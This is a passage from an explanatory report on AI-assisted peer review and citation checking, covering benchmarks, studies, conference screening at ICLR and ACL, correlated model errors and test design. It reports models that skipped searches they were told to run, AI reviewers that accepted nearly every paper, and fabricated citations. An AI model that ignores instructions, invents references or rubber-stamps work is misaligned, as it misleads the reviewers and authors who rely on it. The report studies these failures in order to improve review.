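The benchmark contains 6,475 genuine and 2,967 faulty references. The researchers deliberately introduced the errors in 2,500 of the faulty references and collected the other 467 from real manuscripts. As in HALLMARK, a reference to a real work can count as faulty if its details are wrong. The table gives rates calculated from the published counts.

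| System | Detection, generated | False positives, generated | Detection, real-world | False positives, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's checker | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

CiteAudit's checker has the best overall balance on both sets, but Shi and colleagues scored it on a benchmark they built themselves. To label the references, they had a search-based model retrieve evidence, which they then checked by hand. Their checker follows a similar procedure, so its verdicts and the labels may share some errors. A test on HALLMARK, or on another collection that neither team built, would be more convincing.

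The false-positive rates of the other systems are puzzling. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the generated set but nearly half of those in the real-world set, while Sonnet 4.5's rate was much lower in the real-world set. Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the generated set is a good substitute for real errors. Their statistical evidence is that GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in both sets, but this does not measure false alarms on genuine references, and GPTZero's own false-positive rate almost tripled from the generated set to the real-world set.

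The researchers watched general-purpose models through their web interfaces and found that the models didn't reliably search, even when told to. They offer this as a partial explanation for the models' poor results. Without a record of the queries and results, nobody can tell whether a verdict came from a search or from memory.

If 2% of references were faulty, CiteAudit's checker would have a precision of about 27% at its real-world error rates, close to that of HALLMARK's two-stage system on its held-out set. Shi and colleagues report a precision of 75%, but on a set in which 14% of the references are faulty.

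### Comparing a claim with the passage it cites

HALLMARK and CiteAudit check only the details of a reference, so a miscited work passes both. To find out whether a work supports a claim, an evaluator has to compare the two texts:

1. Write down the claim that the citation is supposed to support.
2. Find the passage in the cited work that bears on it, and quote the passage with its location.
3. Compare the scope and strength of the claim with those of the passage.
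4. Return *supported*, *partly supported*, *not supported*, *contradicted* or *cannot tell*. For a claim with partial support, identify the part that goes too far.

Suppose Brandvold and Ishikura's paper did exist, and that under Lemma 4 the expected number of errors can't rise if the checker is wrong on fewer than one step in ten *and its mistakes are independent of one another*. The memo leaves out the independence condition, so the lemma only partly supports the memo's claim, and the evaluator should determine whether the team's checker meets that condition. If the checker makes the same mistake throughout a proof, the lemma doesn't apply, even though the memo quotes the error rate correctly.

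An evaluator that already treats a claim as true may wrongly judge that a passage supports it. The prompt for a judge of clinical claims in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) guards against this by allowing only the quoted passage as evidence. The judge can use the original question to work out which patients the claim is about, but not as evidence for the claim. It has to reason before giving a verdict, and a contradiction on one point outweighs support on all the others.

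If that judge can't decide between two verdicts, it has to choose the one that gives the claim less credit. This rule makes sense when the quotation is supposed to be sufficient evidence by itself. But a reviewer of papers often has only an abstract, and the supporting result may be behind a paywall. If the reviewer then answers *not supported*, it blames the author for its own lack of access. It should instead answer *cannot tell* and name the missing text, and answer *not supported* only if it has read the relevant parts of the work.

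The legal benchmark *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) also tests whether a source applies to the case at hand, because a lawyer can quote a real statute accurately and still cite the wrong one. In an audit, a model judge's labels for existence, fidelity and applicability agreed well with a legal expert's (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But that figure combines all three labels, and existence is probably the easiest to judge.

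### Claims that go further than their source

A cited passage may be on the right topic but support only a weaker claim than the one made. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such overstatements into five kinds. The table uses the paper's examples, except for the one about dates, which is adapted from the memo.

| What changes | The source says | The claim says |
|---|---|---|
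| Relation | An adverse event is associated with a drug | The drug causes the event |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial studied children with one form of prolonged seizure | The result holds for patients with prolonged seizures generally |
| Date | No model had solved more than 41% by last year | No model has solved more than 41% |
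| Number | Each Ebola case typically leads to 1.5 to 2.0 others | Each case leads to 2.0 others |

In every row, the source exists and is about the right subject, so neither a database lookup nor a quick relevance check would find a problem.

The researchers built 198 pairs of claims to test whether judges notice when a cited passage doesn't support a claim. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one is slightly stronger, and the passage supports only the weaker one, which serves as a matched control. Two annotators independently reviewed every candidate pair, and the researchers resolved disagreements before selecting the final set.

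Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) rated each claim separately. When asked in an ordinary prompt whether the passage supported the claim, they failed to give the overstated claim a lower score in 47.2% of cases. The failure rate fell to 24.5% when they were asked whether the passage warranted a claim of that strength.

Drawing the judges' attention to the strength of the claim seems to have been enough to produce the gain. A prompt that listed all five kinds of overstatement did no better than one that mentioned only strength, and a prompt with irrelevant criteria had a failure rate of 50.9%. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the source justifies the claim *as worded*, rather than whether it supports the claim.

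These failure rates don't measure how often a judge accepted an overstatement. With the ordinary prompt, a judge could choose only full, partial or no support, and giving both claims in a pair the same rating counted as a failure. A judge therefore failed if it rated both claims "partially supported" or rejected both, even though it had fully accepted neither. It also failed if the program couldn't read its reply. A simple measure of word overlap failed on only 32.8% of pairs, but its finer scale makes ties less likely, so this result doesn't establish that counting shared words is a better check than asking a model.

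Wang and colleagues also chose passages with a visible limit that a claim could exceed, so their results don't show how common such overstatements are in real papers, or how many a judge would miss there. They do show that capable models released in 2026 often fail to distinguish a justified claim from a slightly stronger one, even when they are given the passage and have nothing else to check.

With the ordinary prompt, the judges were best at detecting claims that turned an association into a cause. Changes to numbers, dates and degrees of certainty were harder to detect and are often small, such as a missing "may" or a range reduced to one endpoint. An evaluator can make them easier to spot by listing the passage's qualifications and checking whether the claim keeps each one.

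Having several judges vote may not solve the problem. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that judges disagree about how much support a citation needs, and argues that a majority vote only averages their different thresholds. It instead measures judges against labels it treats as correct. A conference could do the same with a sample of citations from its own field, provided the people who label the sample read the cited passages. The sample should include supported claims as well as overstated ones, because otherwise a judge that rejects every claim would get a perfect score.

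## Combining the checks in one review process

Each check supplies something a language-model evaluator lacks when it reads an argument. Miscited works have their own row in the table because a database lookup can't detect them.

| Failure | What the evaluator lacks | Check that supplies it | What the check still misses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | The state of the matter on the relevant date | Date check against a current record | Changes that the record doesn't list yet | A reviewer who has seen the newer source |
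| Misread reasoning | A reliable account of what supports each conclusion | Claim-to-evidence map, then a search for counterexamples | Omissions that nobody looks for, and premises with no answer key | A reviewer who knows the field |
| Accepting a fabricated citation | Evidence that the work exists | Reference lookup | Invented works that resemble real ones | People who have searched for the work themselves, with an appeal for the author |
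| Accepting a miscited work | The text of the cited work | Comparison of the claim with the cited passage | Texts behind a paywall, and slight overstatements | A reviewer who has read the passage |

The last column lists only people. A model can collect evidence for every row, but it raises too many false alarms to be allowed to impose a penalty by itself.

### Choosing an order

A review pipeline can first look up the references, then check dates, map claims to evidence, assess the reasoning, and leave the decision to a human. Nobody seems to have tested this order against another, so the case for it rests on which stages need results from others.

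The lookup comes first because it requires no understanding of the argument and the later stages depend on its results. Checking whether a source is still current only makes sense if the source exists, and a nonexistent paper shouldn't count as evidence in the map. An author may take days to send a copy of a work that no database has, so it helps to ask early. When the lookup finds a work, the pipeline can immediately compare the cited passage with the claim.

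The date check comes before the map of the text's claims because a map built on an outdated figure can look sound. The map comes before the reasoning check because an evaluator that hasn't established what the text claims may attack something the author never wrote. A person makes the decision last, after seeing the evidence from every stage.

The pipeline should run every stage even when a document fails one. If it rejected the Tessel-300 memo as soon as the lookup failed, the memo's author would replace the reference and resubmit without fixing the other two faults.

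Later stages should receive the evidence that earlier ones found, such as a newer benchmark result, but not reassurances such as "no problem found". In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, judges failed to notice that standards had been replaced after they read a "no problem" report based on an incomplete record. In the AAAI-26 system that Biswas and colleagues built, every stage receives the full results of the stages before it. The model can then build on earlier findings, but an early mistake could also persist into the final review.

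### The memo, stage by stage

The memo has no reference list and names the paper by Brandvold and Ishikura in the middle of a paragraph, so a program that reads only bibliographies would find nothing to check. If the program also extracts citations from the running text, it searches for the paper, finds no match and returns *uncertain*, and someone asks the memo's author for a copy. The fabricated citation could still go undetected if the program accepts a real paper with a similar title as a match, or if the author has a chatbot write the missing paper and forwards the result.

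The date check picks out the 41% record and the claim that graduate-level proofs are beyond current models, and then finds the 78% result. It would miss that result if the benchmark's own page were out of date or the search excluded the place where the result appeared. The AAAI-26 system, for example, depended on web search for recent work because its model's training data ended in September 2024, about a year before it wrote its reviews. But its search instructions were to disregard preprints and other work without peer review. This keeps weak sources out of a review, but a two-month-old benchmark record may exist only as a preprint or a company announcement.

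The claim-to-evidence map lists the 30% difference between the teams under the conclusion that a second pass removes 30% of errors, and marks the link as broken. An evaluator that trusts the memo's "therefore" could mark the link as supported. The reasoning stage guards against this by looking for a counterexample. Even if the second pass does nothing, the eleven teams that ran it may have had 30% fewer errors because they were more careful, so the figures can't show that the pass works.

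The reasoning stage also checks the safety argument as if the lemma were real, because the author might find a genuine source for it. Even with a source, the lemma wouldn't show that the pass can safely replace a human reader.

The person who decides now has the failed searches, the newer result with its date, and the counterexample. The evidence no longer supports either the expected gain or the safety of the memo's plan for undergraduate proofs, so the team shouldn't replace its human readers on this evidence. The memo's stated reason for keeping human readers on graduate-level proofs no longer holds either, but that plan may still be right, because a model that solves 78% of the problems still fails on 22%.

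Readers can miss these findings among minor ones in a long review. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5's critiques of conference papers, once rewritten in a neutral format, listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper. The pipeline should therefore put the findings that affect the main conclusions first.

### Screening references at ICLR and ACL

ICLR is one of two conferences that have described how they acted on nonexistent references in 2026. It used a system to extract the references from each submission and check them against several bibliographic databases and a web search. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, reviewed the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the conference, then checked every flag, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. They rejected all papers with confirmed hallucinated references and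 gave authors a way to appeal.

The chairs' example of a false alarm is a paper whose title the citing authors had translated into English. Every database may list such a paper only under its original title, so searching for its authors' names could help even if searching more databases doesn't.

ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions (4.0%) for procedural or content violations of all kinds. Its account doesn't include a breakdown of these rejections, the number of wrong flags or the number of successful appeals, so the screening's precision is unknown. However, the chairs considered the false-positive rate high enough to justify that checking.

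The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs a leading conference on language processing, did its automated check after accepting papers. Human reviewers had already found nonexistent references in many submissions, which the conference rejected. According to the program chairs, the automated system then flagged possible problems in accepted papers, and program chairs and senior area chairs confirmed that over 100 of these papers cited nonexistent works. The chairs rejected them too, while acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans.

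Correcting the references did not get the papers reinstated. According to an update to the chairs' statement, affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, a decision reached in a meeting with the association's executive. The proceedings give a total of 2,296 accepted papers (ACL, 2026), so roughly 4% were affected if that total and the count of affected papers cover the same tracks.

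*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references published at ACL and the related conferences NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025.

The ACL chairs explain that they used the automated system at that stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. The delay was a problem because reviewers had already reviewed every affected paper and the authors had already received an acceptance. ICLR's experience suggests that a conference can run the check before making decisions.

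### Accuracy of the AAAI-26 reviews

AAAI-26 used its AI reviews to advise people, who made all the decisions. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but also 0.22 points higher for making technical errors and 0.38 points higher for overemphasizing minor issues.

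In written comments, some respondents complained that the AI reviewer misread equations and tables. The team had seen this problem in early tests with PDFs alone, so it also gave the model a text version of each paper. The most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

Among the program committee members and chairs who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Slightly more, 49.4%, agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. They may have ignored useful findings, or the findings may have been minor or already familiar. The respondents chose to take part, and the survey measured their opinions without checking them against known errors.

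The team also checked whether its reviewer had invented any references. GPTZero's citation checker examined 1,356 citations in 100 of the AI reviews, labelled two as fake and marked eight as uncertain. People then confirmed that all ten works existed, though one citation gave the wrong venue. They checked only those ten, so they would have missed any invented work that the tool passed.

A second model screened the finished AI reviews for problems such as revealed author identities, offensive language and missing sections. It didn't have access to the papers, so it couldn't have checked whether a review had misread a table.

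### When a second evaluator helps

The Decoder notes that at least three reviewers read each of the NeurIPS 2025 papers in which GPTZero found fabricated citations. Extra reviewers don't help if they all skip the reference list, and neither do extra language models that share the same weakness.

Suppose each of two evaluators misses 30% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 9% of the faults. If their errors are identical, both miss 30%. In general, if each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

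$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

A second evaluator also adds false alarms, and the effect depends on how the pipeline combines the two evaluators' verdicts. In the table, each evaluator catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound items, and the correlation between the evaluators' errors is the same for missed faults and false alarms.

| Errors | Detection rate, one flag is enough | False-positive rate, one flag is enough | Detection rate, both must flag | False-positive rate, both must flag |
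|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*ρ* = 0) | 91% | 19% | 49% | 1% |
| Partly shared (*ρ* = 0.5) | 80.5% | 14.5% | 59.5% | 5.5% |
| Identical (*ρ* = 1) | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

Accepting a flag from either evaluator makes sense if a person will check every flag. Requiring both to agree is better when a flag does some harm by itself. ICLR used the stricter rule for AI-written reviews, notifying area chairs only when two detectors both labelled a review as entirely generated.

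Measurements of shared errors come mostly from tasks other than reviewing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on public collections of test results and found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. In one collection, two related models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so for 99.9%. Choosing evaluators from two developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

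*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar in multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors may not be the only reason for the vote's lower score, because weaker models can also outvote a strong one. Without the answer key, an organizer can't be sure in advance which model will do best.

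Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. If two reviewers each missed 30% of faults and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, about 25% of faults would get past both. With the correlations typical of human forecasters, 11% to 15% would. These percentages are only illustrative, because reviewing errors may not correlate as forecasting errors do.

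Litvak's test on psychology papers gives more direct evidence. All eleven systems missed the same 7 of the 100 planted errors, and all 7 were deletions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29, 48 and 58 errors. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed about 8 of the same errors, and the other eight systems should have caught most of those. Pooling different systems was still worthwhile, but it didn't help with the type of error that none of them checked for.

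An organizer can use planted faults to measure how often two evaluators miss the same ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies a suitable measure to test questions. Among the pairs of answers with at least one error, it counts those in which both answers contain the same error. The equivalent for a review pipeline is to take the faults that at least one evaluator missed and calculate the share that both missed. If each evaluator misses 30% of the faults, this share is about 18% when their errors are independent and 100% when they miss the same faults.

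The second evaluator can also verify the first one's findings instead of reviewing the paper afresh. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare the claims in 100 papers with the authors' code, then ran a separate pass that tried to refute the agent's findings. The system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10.0% to be either incorrect or trivial. That is high precision, but it doesn't show how many discrepancies the system missed. Access to the code probably matters as much as the second pass, because it lets the evaluator check claims that can't be checked from the paper alone.

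### Consistent scores can still be wrong

An evaluator is consistent if it gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same paper, and correct if that verdict is right. Consistency is easier to measure because it doesn't require an answer key.

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a news report, describes a University of Auckland study published on 14 October 2026. Zongrui Yang and his team generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, repeating each evaluation ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. For 91.5% to 100% of papers, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other.

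Voss seems too harsh in presenting the 56.5% as a basic failure, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If every paper were equally easy to score consistently, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would meet that standard for about 54% of papers. The reported figures are therefore compatible with fairly steady scoring, though they don't show whether the scores were right.

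A model that accepted everything would be perfectly consistent. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) describes his study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference with an acceptance rate below 25%. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds.

Averaging repeated scores doesn't fix this. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on abstracts. Averaging up to five runs reduced random variation but left the scores too high. With a fixed threshold for acceptance, agreement with the true outcomes stayed at about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance.

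Guo's experiment shows that two models can each review papers consistently and still disagree widely. He had successive versions of several models review ICLR 2027 submissions that were still awaiting decisions. On the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 82% of the papers it reviewed a score on the accept side of the threshold, while Opus 5.5 did so for 12%. Repeating the reviews moved only one paper across the threshold for each version. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, and two Gemini models differed by 53 percentage points on 60 papers.

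Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't bring their acceptance rates close to each other. Opus 4.6 then rated 92% of papers as accepts, and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. The two versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of another 57 papers. A conference that used a fixed score threshold would therefore have to reset it for each version, even if the ranking remained useful.

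The gap is just as wide between models in use at the same time. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and the share each rated weak accept or higher ranged from 7% to 99%.

The stricter Opus version didn't seem to make many more false objections. Its critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model judged that the paper's text contradicted 5% of them, compared with 8% for Opus 4.6. At those rates, both versions raise roughly one contradicted objection per paper. The versions differ mostly in how many weaknesses they report and how much weight they give them, and we can't evaluate those differences with a measure of consistency.

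### Testing the pipeline

A test with planted faults measures correctness directly. It needs faults of each kind, because good results on one say little about the others, and a matched control for every fault. The memo could supply four pairs:

| Planted fault | Matched control | Reason the review must give |
|---|---|---|
| The memo cites the 41% record after the 78% result | The same sentence in a memo dated before that result | A newer result exists |
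| The teams choose whether to run a second pass | A lottery assigns the teams | The two groups may have differed from the start |
| The memo cites Brandvold and Ishikura | It cites a real paper that proves the lemma | Nobody can find the work |
| A real lemma requires independent mistakes, and the memo omits this | The memo states the condition and shows that its checker meets it | The source supports the claim only under a condition |

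The control for the second pair is imperfect because 24 teams is a small sample, even with a lottery. But if a review still objects that the teams chose for themselves, the evaluator has ignored the text and repeated a standard complaint.

The test should use papers that the models haven't seen. Guo gave Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers from ICLR 2026, and it named a first author for 27 of them, correctly each time. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) has a design worth copying. It used submissions from after the models' training cutoffs, fixed the answer key in advance, had an independent model score the reviews, and had people check a sample of the scores. It also had a model act as editor and combine several reviews. A test should cover that step too, because the AAAI-26 system and ProReviewer both left faults out of the final review that were in their notes.

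A fault should count as caught only if the review gives the right reason. Dycke and Gurevych's averages showed that reviewers barely reacted to broken logic, but not whether any review named the fault. A model can do much of this scoring. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts and a model rated 226 review points for qualities such as soundness and severity. The model agreed with the experts about as well (0.624) as they agreed with one another (0.597). This supports using a model to score reviews, but it also shows that people often disagree about what makes a good objection. Planted faults make scoring easier because the scorer knows what to look for.

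Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a pipeline catches 35 of 50 planted faults, its measured detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Confirming a low false-positive rate takes an even larger sample. A pipeline that flags none of *n* sound items could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so a test would need about 300 sound items, with none flagged, to show that the rate is below 1%.

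Some of the items should go through the pipeline several times. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, two model judges graded the same 52 submissions four times each. A submission passes only if it satisfies every relevant criterion on a list, so one changed rating can reverse the result. A pipeline that rejects a paper for failing any one of several checks has the same weakness. If five independent checks each give the same verdict when rerun 95% of the time, all five do so only about 77% of the time.

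The organizer should rerun the whole test whenever the model changes, and periodically even when its name stays the same, since the false-positive rates that Kim and colleagues measured rose within four months. Computing costs should not prevent this. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports that its 23,652 reviews cost about $1,380 at October 2026 prices, or 5.8 cents each. Writing good faults and controls takes far more work, but the organizer can reuse them if they stay private, so that no model learns them in training.

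### False accusations and missed faults

How certain a flag has to be depends on what happens next. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a flag when the item is sound, *M* the cost of doing nothing when it is faulty, and *p* the chance that the flag is right. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Suppose missing a fabricated citation does 20 units of harm, and asking the author for a copy does 1 unit of harm when the work is real. Asking is then worthwhile once *p*, the probability that the flagged citation is fabricated, exceeds about 5%. If wrongly rejecting a paper does 100 units of harm, rejection is worthwhile only once *p* exceeds 83%. At the fabrication rate estimated for arXiv, only about 9% of the flags from HALLMARK's two-stage checker would be right. Under these made-up values, that is high enough to justify asking the author but far too low to justify rejecting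 the paper.

*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay critical of conference reviewing, describes how the organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning flagged about 800 reviews as violating the ban on language models and checked every one by hand. They then rejected about 500 papers by the reviewers responsible. The essay ridicules the checking as a poor use of human labour, but the severity of the penalty made it necessary. If just 2% of the flags had been wrong, skipping the check would have led to about 16 false accusations, and a falsely accused reviewer could have lost every paper they had submitted.

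Some missed faults also do more harm than others. A fabricated citation in a background remark does little harm, but the citation to Brandvold and Ishikura is the only support for the claim that a team can safely stop using human readers. Missing a fabrication there could let errors through in every proof the team handles afterwards. That risk justifies a more thorough search, but it doesn't make the author more likely to have been dishonest. While the team waits for a copy of the paper, it can treat the safety claim as unsupported and keep its human readers, without accusing anyone.
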